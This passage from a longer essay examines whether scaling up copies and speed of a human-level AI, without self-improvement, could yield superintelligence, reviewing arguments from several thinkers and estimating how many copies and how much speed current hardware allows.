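Genewein and colleagues suppose that individual models stop improving at the human level while effective compute keeps growing tenfold each year. An owner who could run 1,000 instances at first could run 10,000 after a year and 100 million after five, or one million at a hundred times the speed. They ask whether this would be superintelligence and, if five years were not enough, whether ten or fifteen would be. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of such instances would still fall short.

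To pass their test for superintelligence, the copies would have to outperform tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem. In that time, 50,000 experts would do 500,000 person-years of work. A million copies running at a hundred times human speed would do 100 million person-years in one year, 200 times as much. Reasoning that would take a person ten years, with each step depending on the one before, would take one copy about five weeks.

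The copies thus do more than enough work, but the comparison assumes that a year of one copy's work is worth a year of an expert's. A human-level AI only has to match the median person, yet it has to beat a group of experts. Having 200 average people for every mathematician may not help with a problem in advanced mathematics, because all of them might fail to understand it.

Genewein and colleagues offer two ways to narrow this gap. The first human-level AI would already be superhuman at many tasks, so its copies would be too. An owner could also use many lifetimes of simulated experience to fine-tune one instance as a specialist before copying it. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it counts as self-improvement if the AI creates its own lessons. People could design the lessons instead, but they would have to teach expert-level skills in every field the test covers.

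The test also requires good coordination, the premise Sotala defends most optimistically. People in large groups have a reason to leave work to others when everyone shares the benefit. Copies that shared one goal and had no interest in their own survival would not have this reason, and they might misunderstand one another less because they think in the same terms. He admits that uploads might cooperate no better than people. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether near-identical models can gain much from working together.

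They nevertheless think that a group could go far beyond human level even if every member stayed near it. They think this could happen even if systems trained on human ideas cannot form fundamentally new concepts of their own. In their view, that limit might cap each AI while more copies, faster computation and better organisation continued to increase what the group could do. Someone who judges superintelligence by what a system achieves can accept this argument, but it does not establish the strong conclusion about a single mind.

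Their main reservation is that scaling may not be able to continue for long enough, since each increase requires more chips, energy and investment. They think the cost would perhaps be a minor obstacle if progress came mainly from better algorithms or self-improvement, but may become a major bottleneck if it came only from scaling. Ruling out self-improvement makes reliance on scaling alone more likely, because only human researchers could then find the efficiency gains that account for part of the tenfold yearly growth. With no such gains at all, the 1,000 instances in their example would become about 740,000 after five years instead of 100 million.

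## The case that scale falls short

Suppose there were enough chips to run a million copies of a human-level AI at a hundred times human speed. Critics doubt that the result would be a superintelligence for two reasons, which need different evidence. Some think the extra speed and copies would increase the amount of thinking without improving its quality. Others accept that more computation improves a mind, but think the improvements shrink so quickly that a thousandfold increase would achieve little.

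### A faster mind of the same kind

The best-known illustration of the doubt that speed can improve the quality of thought comes from a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. Presumably it would not. A dog could not do algebra at any speed, because its mind lacks whatever algebra requires.

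The dog example shows that speed can't always make up for a missing ability, but it doesn't show that people are missing one. A dog that lived a thousand years would accumulate little knowledge, while a person could write down what worked, study what others had written and start each century knowing more than at the start of the last. The analogy can't settle whether some possible mind stands to humans as humans stand to dogs, because that is the point in dispute.

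In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom gave further reasons to think that minds differ in quality. Other animals differ from humans in more than speed, and some people with otherwise normal minds lack a particular ability, such as recognising a simple tune, that thinking faster would not give them. He inferred that there may be talents no human has, and that a machine could have them without using more computing power than a human brain. The inference is hard to test because nobody can describe a talent that everyone lacks, but the differences between species make it plausible.

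Bostrom thought a quality superintelligence could solve problems that a fast mind or a large group could not solve directly. He added that all three kinds of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because a fast mind or a large group could eventually build a better mind. If AI is not allowed to do AI research, a fast mind can't take this indirect route and is limited to the problems it can solve directly.

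Marcus Hutter, who created the Legg-Hutter score with Shane Legg, also separated speed from intelligence in a 2012 paper, *Can Intelligence Explode?* He imagined digital minds living in a virtual world. As their computers sped up, each mind would have the same thoughts in the same order as before. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, write that the minds might notice only that the physical world outside was slowing down. Running the same agent on a faster computer doesn't change its Legg-Hutter score, because the agent and its environment take turns and the environment waits for the agent to act.

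### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea that minds above the human level could differ in kind from ours. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind could understand. The idea resembles the result in computer science that any general-purpose computer can run any program another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch concluded that speed and memory are the only limits on human understanding, and that technology can extend both. On this view, Vinge's dog is a poor comparison because dogs, unlike people, are not universal explainers.

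If Deutsch is right, a greater mind could differ from a person's only in speed and memory, so a human-level AI with a thousand times the speed and ample memory would lack no other kind of improvement. Superintelligence in Bostrom's third sense could not exist, and failing to produce it would not be a shortcoming of scaling.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, objects to this kind of reasoning. He writes that an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks could perhaps understand human civilisation, but that no such ant will ever exist, and that the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant. He also asks how the ant would come to use the notebooks well.

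The same objection applies to people. Suppose a machine needs $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations to answer a question, and a person works through them by hand at one per second. The person would finish in about 32 million years and might not understand the answer at all. Someone working a thousand times faster would still need about 32,000 years. Deutsch would reply that explaining something is different from working through a calculation, and that a good explanation can be short. Every problem people care about may have a short explanation, but the universality of computers doesn't prove that it does.

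A weaker reply to the doubt about quality is that a group can be more capable than any of its members. Genewein and colleagues give the example of a research institution, which can tackle problems across several fields that no single polymath could. But Bostrom doubted that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. The difference may be that the institution's problems divide into parts that its members can solve separately, whereas a great novel depends on one person's judgment throughout.

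### The abstraction barrier

More recently, Alexander Lerchner, another author of the DeepMind study, proposed that AI systems trained mainly on human writing may face an "abstraction barrier" that confines them to the concepts people already have. If so, they could recombine those concepts faster than anyone and remember far more of them, but they could not add a fundamentally new one.

Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models receive, but with the science limited to what people knew before Newton. They consider it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. People developed such concepts over a long period by observing the world, proposing theories and testing them, whereas a language model receives the results in words.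 If they are right, rapid gains on benchmarks may reflect mastery of what people already understand, and progress could slow once models reach the limits of that knowledge.

The thought experiment is weaker evidence against scaling than it looks. People took more than two centuries to get from Newton to general relativity, and they had telescopes and laboratories. A fair comparison would give human scholars the same old books and no instruments, and they would probably fail too. So the example may show that new physics requires new observations rather than that machines lack an ability people have. Genewein and colleagues themselves say that new concepts have to be tested against physical reality, and that this testing can go only as fast as physical processes allow.

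Lerchner also makes a philosophical argument in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), a paper about consciousness. Physical processes are continuous, and a computer's voltages count as symbols only because someone has divided them into a finite set of meaningful states. He argues that only an agent with experiences can make that division. According to Genewein and colleagues, this argument implies that computation alone could not discover new basic concepts. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) summarises the objection as the claim that computational systems often presuppose the abstractions they supposedly generate. It also draws on Immanuel Kant, who treated concepts as rules that make structured experience possible. On that view, a new concept makes new thoughts possible rather than only summarising known patterns.

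Even someone who accepts Lerchner's account of symbols could resist this conclusion. Suppose a program sorts raw measurements into categories that nobody has used before, and these predict future measurements better than the old categories did. The program would have done the scientifically useful part of forming a concept, whether or not it experienced anything.

Existing systems have gone beyond what people knew. Genewein and colleagues cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two programs that use language models to search for better computer code and have found new mathematical constructions and algorithms. They also mention a more striking case, a proof constructed with AI that the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can have solutions that blow up after a finite time. These results don't disprove that the barrier exists, because a new proof may combine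 old concepts in a way nobody had tried. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to machines, because a computer can check a proof without an experiment.

A human-level AI would not necessarily be able to form new concepts, even though people can. "Human-level" here means the level of an ordinary person, and very few people have ever introduced a fundamental concept into science. A machine could match the median person on nearly every task and still lack the ability that produced calculus. A million copies of that machine would all lack it too, whereas a million people would include a few who had it.

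### Intelligence and its setting

In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet, who later created the first of the ARC tests, doubted that anyone could increase intelligence just by improving a brain. He argued that intelligence belongs to a larger system that includes a body, an upbringing and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days. Children who grow up without human contact never acquire language. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had few words, no writing and little to learn from. Chollet compared tuning a brain to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory when the rest of the line would still limit the output.

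He also argued that if a better brain were enough, people with exceptional IQs would solve the biggest unsolved problems and take over the world, but they generally do neither.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of superintelligence, answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by MIRI, the institute he co-founded. He argued that humans vary little in intelligence because they all have the same basic kind of brain. Even exceptional people don't have brains a hundred times the normal size or think ten thousand times as fast, so in his view their achievements don't show the limits of machines that do. He compared inferring such limits from exceptional people to studying the cleverest chimpanzees, seeing that none builds rockets, and concluding that no human could reach the Moon.

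Part of the dispute is mathematical. Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the average includes vast numbers of worlds without any patterns, and we don't live in one. He used a coin of unknown bias as an example. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, a rule due to Laplace gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

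$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives tails a probability of one in six. It can learn almost any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts heads with a probability of 73%. But it can't detect that a coin is alternating between heads and tails, which a person would soon see. Some methods are therefore more general than others in any world that has patterns, and the theorem doesn't imply that people are the most general.

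Yudkowsky's main example of a machine surpassing what people had learned was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days. The example supports scaling less than it seems to, because the program, like AlphaZero, improved by training on its own games, which counts as self-improvement here. Go also has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, so a program can play millions of games overnight. That kind of practice isn't possible in drug development, where a trial can take ten years.

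Chollet's view, too, counts only partly against scaling. He believed that civilisation, with its billions of brains and its books and tools, solves problems that no individual could. A large population of AI copies with access to the same books and tools would add to that civilisation. But his argument does rule out the assumption that the copies' achievements would grow in proportion to their number while their surroundings stayed the same.

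Even Yudkowsky, whose side of the debate expects the most from faster thinking, accepted a version of this limit. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times as fast and who could use computers but could not run new physics or biology experiments. He suggested that progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, though he offered the figure as an illustration rather than an estimate.

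### Thorstad's objections without the loop

David Thorstad uses diminishing returns to argue against the claim that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The claim that AI could be scaled that far without self-improvement is different, so each of his five objections must be reassessed against it.

**Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.** Thorstad considers sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence so unlikely in advance that only very strong evidence could make it credible. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Scaling doesn't require such acceleration, since a thousandfold gain could come from decades of ordinary growth, which could then stop. But the objection still applies to anyone who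 extends the recent growth in computing power far into the future. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model that projected an infinite world population by 2026 if growth continued on its existing course. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

**Good ideas become harder to find.** This objection applies to the human researchers who have to make chips cheaper without AI's help, and to the AI copies if their job is to make discoveries. It doesn't apply to copying itself, because starting another copy requires no new idea.

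**Bottlenecks.** Thorstad's argument is a version of Amdahl's law, in which the slowest part of a computation limits the speed of the whole. This limits a single mind with or without self-improvement. It doesn't limit copying in the same way, because each copy has its own slow parts and all the copies run at once. The bottlenecks for copying are outside the computer, in mining materials, building factories and generating power. Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight, but scaling over many years doesn't require that.

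**Physical constraints.** Physical limits are a stronger objection to scaling than to self-improvement, because scaling depends on more or better hardware, while an AI that improves itself might get more out of the same chips. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that denser circuits overheat, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These constraints limit how good each chip can become. They are less of an obstacle to making more chips of the same quality, though spending on factories and electricity would grow with the number of chips.

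**Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** This objection applies even without self-improvement, so it is the most serious one for scaling. The linear gains in chess and Go that Thorstad cites come from a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found the same pattern in protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. Thorstad invites anyone who dislikes these measures to supply others that show exponential improvement.

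Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that partly meets this demand. The International AI Safety Report found that progress had accelerated on many machine-learning benchmarks, which they take to suggest that capabilities have recently grown faster than linearly over time. But developers also improved their algorithms and training data in those years, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of more computation.

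Most of the rest of Thorstad's paper doesn't apply to scaling without self-improvement. He disputes Chalmers's claim that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, and Bostrom's claim that improving a machine gets easier as the machine gets smarter, but scaling depends on neither claim. He does consider running AI on faster or more numerous hardware, which he thinks is likely to happen but unlikely to cause an intelligence explosion. A supporter of scaling can accept that, since an enormous workforce of human-level machines could be powerful without causing an intelligence explosion.

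### What chess says about diminishing returns

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used chess to make the argument in a 2018 post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. The ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, even though computing power had grown exponentially and the efficiency of chess algorithms had grown at a similar rate.

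Felten then asked what would happen if designing intelligent machines were like chess. If a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence $I$, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k \log I,$$

and intelligence at time $T$ grows roughly as $T \log T$, which is barely faster than a straight line. He did not claim to know that machine design works this way, but he found it very plausible and thought that believers in an explosion had to show otherwise.

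The equation describes self-improvement, because intelligence appears on both sides. Without that loop, if ability rises by the same amount each time computation grows tenfold, as Felten's evidence suggests, a thousandfold increase in computation brings three such gains. In chess, even that may overstate the effect of scaling, because part of the rise in ratings came from people writing better programs.

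But linear gains in ability can still have very unequal results. The programs on Felten's chart passed the best human players and kept improving at much the same rate. *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares Komodo, a leading program of 2016, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Komodo's rating of 3,358 was 476 points above Carlsen's, which gives it an expected score of about 94%. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a best-of-five match 99.8% of the time. Small advantages also add up over the many decisions in a long project, and they can have large effects when the best competitor takes the whole market.

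### Computational complexity

Ramez Naam based his objection on computational complexity, the study of how much more computation a problem needs as it gets larger. He gave the example of simulating molecules. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but these simulations are still hard because the computation required rises so steeply with the size of the molecule. Even the fastest and least accurate methods need four times as much computation when the size doubles.

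He thought that designing a mind might be similar. Suppose the effort needed to design a mind of intelligence $N$ is proportional to $N^2$. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can make twice the effort, which is enough to design a mind only about 1.4 ($\sqrt{2}$) times as intelligent as the team. The new mind would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it. Branwen replies that the AI could do better by copying itself, and that the calculation assumes a fixed amount of computation when the AI could acquire more.

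Without self-improvement, the AI doesn't have to design a mind, but the same mathematics applies to its other work. The table shows how a thousandfold increase in computation affects the largest problem a given method can solve in a given time.

| Cost of a problem of size $N$ | Largest problem with 1,000 times the computation |
|---|---|
| Proportional to $N$ | 1,000 times as large |
| Proportional to $N^2$ | About 32 times as large |
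| Proportional to $N^3$ | 10 times as large |
| Proportional to $2^N$ | About 10 items larger |

The last row is the most discouraging: if the old machine could handle 50 items, the new one can handle only 60. Naam gave the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities and becomes exponentially harder to solve exactly as cities are added.

Branwen replies that these figures describe exact methods in the worst case, and that people rarely need exact answers or solutions to the worst cases. Researchers have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. A delivery company would gain almost nothing by closing that gap. Perfect play in chess and Go is also far beyond any computer, yet programs beat every human.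 Naam had listed some forms of protein folding among the exponentially hard problems, and DeepMind's AlphaFold has since reached superhuman performance in that field.

A machine can sometimes avoid a hard problem instead of solving it. Breaking a code by trying every key takes twice as long for each extra bit in the key, so ten more bits would cancel a thousandfold increase in computation. Branwen describes how the US National Security Agency has got around such obstacles by intercepting computers in the post, exploiting software bugs and stealing keys, none of which requires solving the mathematical problem that protects the code.

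The reply is a good answer to the claim that complexity theory sets a low ceiling on AI, but it is a weaker argument for scaling, because many of these successes came from better methods rather than more computation. Copies of a human-level AI could invent a better method for planning routes without doing AI research, but designing a new kind of neural network for protein folding would be AI research, so only people could do it under the ban on self-improvement.

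Theory may not be enough to determine how far approximation can go. Genewein and colleagues argue that for many problems the only way to learn how good an approximate solution can be, and how much computation it needs, is to find it and run it. Branwen likewise concludes that complexity classes are too general to be very informative about what humans or machines can do.

He adds an example from biology. A mouse has about 284 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human about 113 times as many as a cat, but it would be hard to argue that intelligence rises in the same proportion. Each extra neuron seems to have added less than the one before, yet humans, unlike cats, have transformed the planet. Like the comparison of humans with apes, this example can't separate the effects of brain size from those of brain design, but it shows that small gains in ability can have very large effects.

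### The facts in dispute

Supporters and critics of scaling disagree about several matters of fact:

- **Are there problems that an ordinary mind could never solve, whatever time and notes it had?** Vinge and Bostrom thought so, while Deutsch thinks people can understand anything that is understandable. If such problems exist, speed alone will not solve them.
- **Can a system trained on human concepts form new ones?** If it can't, copying it will not help unless new concepts can emerge from the group.
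- **How much does a single system improve with each tenfold increase in computation, and do the gains continue above the human level?** Thorstad and Felten expect small gains, but small gains continued for long enough could still pass every human.
- **Do identical copies solve problems together that each fails at alone?** The collective route to superintelligence depends on this.
- **Which valuable problems have good approximate solutions that a machine can find without a new AI design?** Naam's argument applies to the rest.
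- **How much of the work has to wait for experiments, factories and other people?** The larger the share, the less a faster mind can achieve.
- **How long can hardware keep growing if only people improve it?** Even a machine that gains from every extra chip needs someone to make and power the chips.

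## How many copies could be run, and how fast

There are three ways to estimate how many copies of a human-level AI a given stock of chips could run. One starts from the computing power of the brain, another from the computation needed to train a model, and the third from the AI systems that companies already run. The estimates differ widely, largely because nobody knows how much computation a human-level AI would need.

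### An estimate from the brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating the answer. The method he trusts most is to estimate how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's neurons and connections in enough detail to do what the brain does. This gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second, where an operation is one addition, multiplication or similar step. Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as some of the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives it less weight but thinks it weakly suggests that the first range isn't much too low. Overall, he thinks $10^{15}$ operations per second are probably enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that it takes more than $10^{21}$ at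 under 10%.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the on-paper speed of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Programs rarely reach that speed, so $10^{15}$ is a round figure that is still generous. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 H100s would perform $2 \times 10^{20}$ operations per second.

| Operations per second for one mind | Minds that 200,000 chips could run |
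|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | 20 million |
| $10^{15}$ | 200,000 |
| $10^{17}$ | 2,000 |
| $10^{21}$ | One, at a fifth of human speed |

The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). That is 75 times as many chips as in the example, enough to run between 150,000 and 1.5 billion minds across Carlsmith's main range of estimates.

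Carlsmith's figures assume that someone has written the right software, which may be very hard, and that there is enough memory to use the chips fully. He mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who had to keep recalculating the strengths of the connections because storing them all would have taken 10,000 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing them would take 125,000 H100s. An AI wouldn't have to copy the brain so literally, but counting only operations can greatly overstate the number of minds the hardware could run.

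### An estimate from training

A common rule of thumb puts a number on Karnofsky's point that the computers used to train a model can then run many copies of it. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Let $N$ be the number of weights that the model uses for each token, and $D$ the number of tokens in its training data. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or $2N$ operations. Training also requires a backward pass to work out how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as much computation again. Each training token therefore costs about $6N$ operations, and the whole run costs $6ND$. The same computation could instead produce

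$$\frac{6ND}{2N} = 3D \text{ tokens.}$$

The size of the model cancels out. A larger model costs more to run, but its developer needed proportionally more computation to train it.

If a model were trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same amount of compute could generate 45 trillion tokens. If we count a copy that produces 10 tokens per second without pause as one worker, each worker produces about 315 million tokens a year, so 45 trillion tokens is about 143,000 worker-years of output. If training took three months, the same chips could run about 570,000 of these workers at once.

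Published estimates are of similar size or larger. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that the computers used to train GPT-4 could have run about 300,000 copies of it, each producing 10 words per second. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who expects the resources used to train a future "powerful" model to be enough to run millions of instances, in line with the clusters projected for about 2027.

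The calculation leaves out the memory each copy needs. While an AI agent works on a long task, the chips store a record, called the KV cache, of everything it has read and written. Copies on the same chip can share one set of weights, but each needs its own cache. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, more than 85% of the tokens that agents use come from text they have already processed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Reusing this text takes much less computation than processing it again, but the cache still takes up memory.

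Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, now rates chips by how many agents they can serve rather than by arithmetic alone. The measure, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), takes into account memory and communication between chips. The standard workload assumes that each agent already has 262,000 tokens of stored context (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026, in Russian). On this measure, Nvidia's GB300 can serve eight times as many agents as its older H200, although its advantage in raw arithmetic is much smaller. In a test with one large model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output.

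Extended reasoning reduces the number of workers further. In METR's software tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. A copy that produces 10 tokens per second makes 36,000 in an hour. If a human-level AI needed as many tokens as GPT-5 did, the 143,000 worker-years would fall to between about 5,000 and 51,000.

### Estimates from systems already in use

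Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that GPT-5 could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day around September 2025, when OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 480,000 H100s for running its models. Epoch AI based this estimate on the capacity of those chips and the number of messages people were sending to ChatGPT.

The harder step is deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a GPT-5 token did as much work as a human one, OpenAI could deploy about 80 million digital workers. The estimate falls to between 2.4 million and 24 million when it is based on the number of tokens GPT-5 needed in METR's tests. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range of 400,000 to about 300 million.

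The same OpenAI chips could run far fewer brains, about 116,000 if each needs $10^{15}$ operations per second. Because these brains would never sleep, they could work as many hours a day as about 350,000 people, which is still only a twentieth of 7 million.

One reason for the gap is that GPT-5 does very little arithmetic compared with the brain. Epoch AI estimates that it uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At a human thinking pace of about 8 tokens per second, that is at most 5 trillion operations per second, or half of the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range. Perhaps good software needs much less computation than the brain estimates suggest. But GPT-5 also could not do many things people can, and Epoch AI's estimate of the number of workers covers only tasks the model can handle. A system that could do everything an ordinary person can might need considerably more computation,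 so the 7 million figure is better evidence about GPT-5 than about a human-level AI.

A newer estimate, from Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), covers the whole industry. It starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye project shipments from 2025 through 2027, convert these to GB300-equivalent chips, and multiply by the number of agents each chip can serve. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model such as those behind today's coding assistants. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. Running 168 hours a week, they would supply the hours of about 140 to 700 million employees working 40-hour weeks. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. Li and Bye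 warn that slow construction of data centres could delay this, and that their estimate measures hours of work, not its quality.

The result also depends on the kind of work the model does. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* considers a case in which 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips all run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights that uses only 32 billion of them for each token. For requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the chips could produce about 20 billion tokens per second, according to a summary in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. That equals the thinking pace of 2.4 billion people. But a copy that could remember only a few pages would be of limited use as a worker, and if each copy had a longer memory, the chips could run fewer of them.

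On most of these estimates, a thousand copies would therefore be a modest number for a large AI company to run. The main exception would be if human-level AI needed far more computation than today's models.

### Why there might be few copies at first

The first human-level AI may be such an exception. Developers often reach a new ability by spending heavily, before anyone has found a cheap way to do it. If a system reached human level only by running thousands of lines of reasoning in parallel and checking each against the others, a single copy might fill a data centre.

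In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Toby Ord found signs in METR's data that the hourly cost of AI agents rises with the length of the task. He divided the cost of each AI run by the time a person would need for the same task, then compared the resulting hourly rate with a human software engineer's $120. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on tasks that take people 45 minutes, but about $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour on tasks long enough that it failed half the time. Ord suspected the price data overstated the cost of OpenAI's models, perhaps several times over. Even so, every AI model he examined eventually gained less and less from extra spending, while the human cost rose roughly in line with the length of the task.

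His evidence comes from a few models released before 2026, so the prices are out of date. The pattern is still relevant, because the first system to match people on every task will by definition be working near the limit of its ability on the hardest ones. Its developer could announce a human-level AI but be unable to afford to run many copies of it.

This shortage might not last long. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. An owner who could afford only one copy at first could afford about 4,000 six years later without spending more. Whether costs would fall as quickly if only people did the research is a separate question. Genewein and colleagues add that more advanced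 AIs may need much more computation, which would offset some of the savings.

### Why a fast processor does not make a fast mind

People sometimes estimate the speed of a digital mind by comparing neurons with processors. A neuron can fire perhaps 200 times per second, while a processor runs at about 2 billion cycles per second. The ratio suggests that a machine could think ten million times as fast as a person.

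The comparison fails because a neuron's firing and a processor's cycle are different amounts of work. The brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, which can all operate at once. A chip has far fewer arithmetic circuits and has to reuse them many times to run a large network. A model that produces 100 tokens per second on a 2-gigahertz chip takes 20 million cycles per token, so the chip's higher frequency mostly makes up for its smaller number of circuits.

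*The first AI probably won't be very smart*, a 2014 forum discussion, cites a supercomputer that took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity, which is 2,400 times slower than real time. One participant argued that developers would probably have to use all of a computer's speed just to reach human level. Others replied that simulating a brain takes much more computation than running an efficient program that does the same job. Today's language models support the reply, since they already write faster than people, though they aren't yet human-level at everything.

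### What each token has to wait for

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. To produce each one, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Suppose a model uses 32 billion weights per token, each stored in one byte, on a chip that can read 3.2 trillion bytes per second, close to the rate of an H100. Reading the weights takes 10 milliseconds, so the model can't produce more than 100 tokens per second. The arithmetic takes only about 32 microseconds at the chip's rated speed, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

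Operators avoid this waste by serving many users together. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to a few hundred conversations, which produces a few hundred tokens for little more than the cost of one. But each extra conversation adds its own stored record for the chip to read, so every user waits longer. An operator who wants very fast output has to run fewer conversations, and so fewer copies of the model, at once on the same hardware, which makes each token more expensive.

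Dividing the weights among many chips speeds up the reading, because each chip reads only its own share. But the chips then have to exchange results at each layer of the network. If a network has 60 layers with two exchanges each, and every exchange takes 5 microseconds, the exchanges alone take 600 microseconds per token. That limits the model to about 1,700 tokens per second, however many chips it runs on. This is the same kind of limit that Amdahl's law describes.

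Some chips raise these limits by keeping the weights in memory on the processor itself. This memory is much faster to read but holds so little that a large model needs many chips. Engineers can also have a small model draft several tokens for the large model to check in one pass. If the drafts are good, the large model produces several tokens in the time it normally takes to produce one.

### Whether a thousandfold speed-up is in sight

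Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware, measures how many coding agents a system can serve at a guaranteed speed. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it uses speeds of 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second for each agent, which are about 2, 7 and 22 times the human thinking pace that Epoch AI uses. For gpt-oss-120b, a much smaller model, it plans to use speeds of up to 2,000 tokens per second, or about 240 times that pace.

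The advantage shrinks when the AI needs more tokens than a person for the same work. At 180 tokens per second, a model that used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour would finish in 9 to 93 minutes. It would be at most about 6 times as fast as the person, and it might be slower. At 2,000 tokens per second it would be 7 to 72 times as fast, if a model small enough to run at that speed could do the task.

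A thousandfold speed-up would require about 8,300 tokens per second even if every token accomplished as much as a human one. If each token required 120 exchanges between chips, exchanges of one microsecond each would take up all the available time. If the AI needed as many tokens as GPT-5 did in METR's tests, it would have to produce between 28,000 and 280,000 tokens per second. Large models of the present design have no foreseeable way to get close to these speeds, though a speed-up of tens of times looks achievable.

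Even optimistic forecasts put AI's speed far below a thousand times a human's. Amodei expects what he calls "powerful AI" to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. It assumes specialised chips and large gains in algorithmic efficiency while AI is automating AI research. Without that automated research, the same hardware would support fewer or slower copies.

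### Physical limits

Physics allows much faster thinking than any existing machine can achieve. The speed of light sets one limit. A signal takes about half a microsecond to cross a 100-metre hall through optical fibre. If a model spread across the hall needed 120 such crossings for each token, it could produce at most about 17,000 tokens per second, around 2,000 times the human thinking pace. In a machine one metre across, this limit would be a hundred times higher.

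There is also a minimum energy cost for computation. Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ releases at least

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

of energy as heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second. Carlsmith uses this principle to set an upper limit on the computation needed to match a brain. He thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher, but doesn't consider the argument airtight.

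Present chips are far from the Landauer limit. An H100 uses up to 700 watts for about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second, or $3.5 \times 10^{-13}$ joules per operation. This is about 100 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. A single operation erases many bits. Even if it erased a thousand, chips could in principle become about 100,000 times as efficient, though nobody knows how to build such chips.

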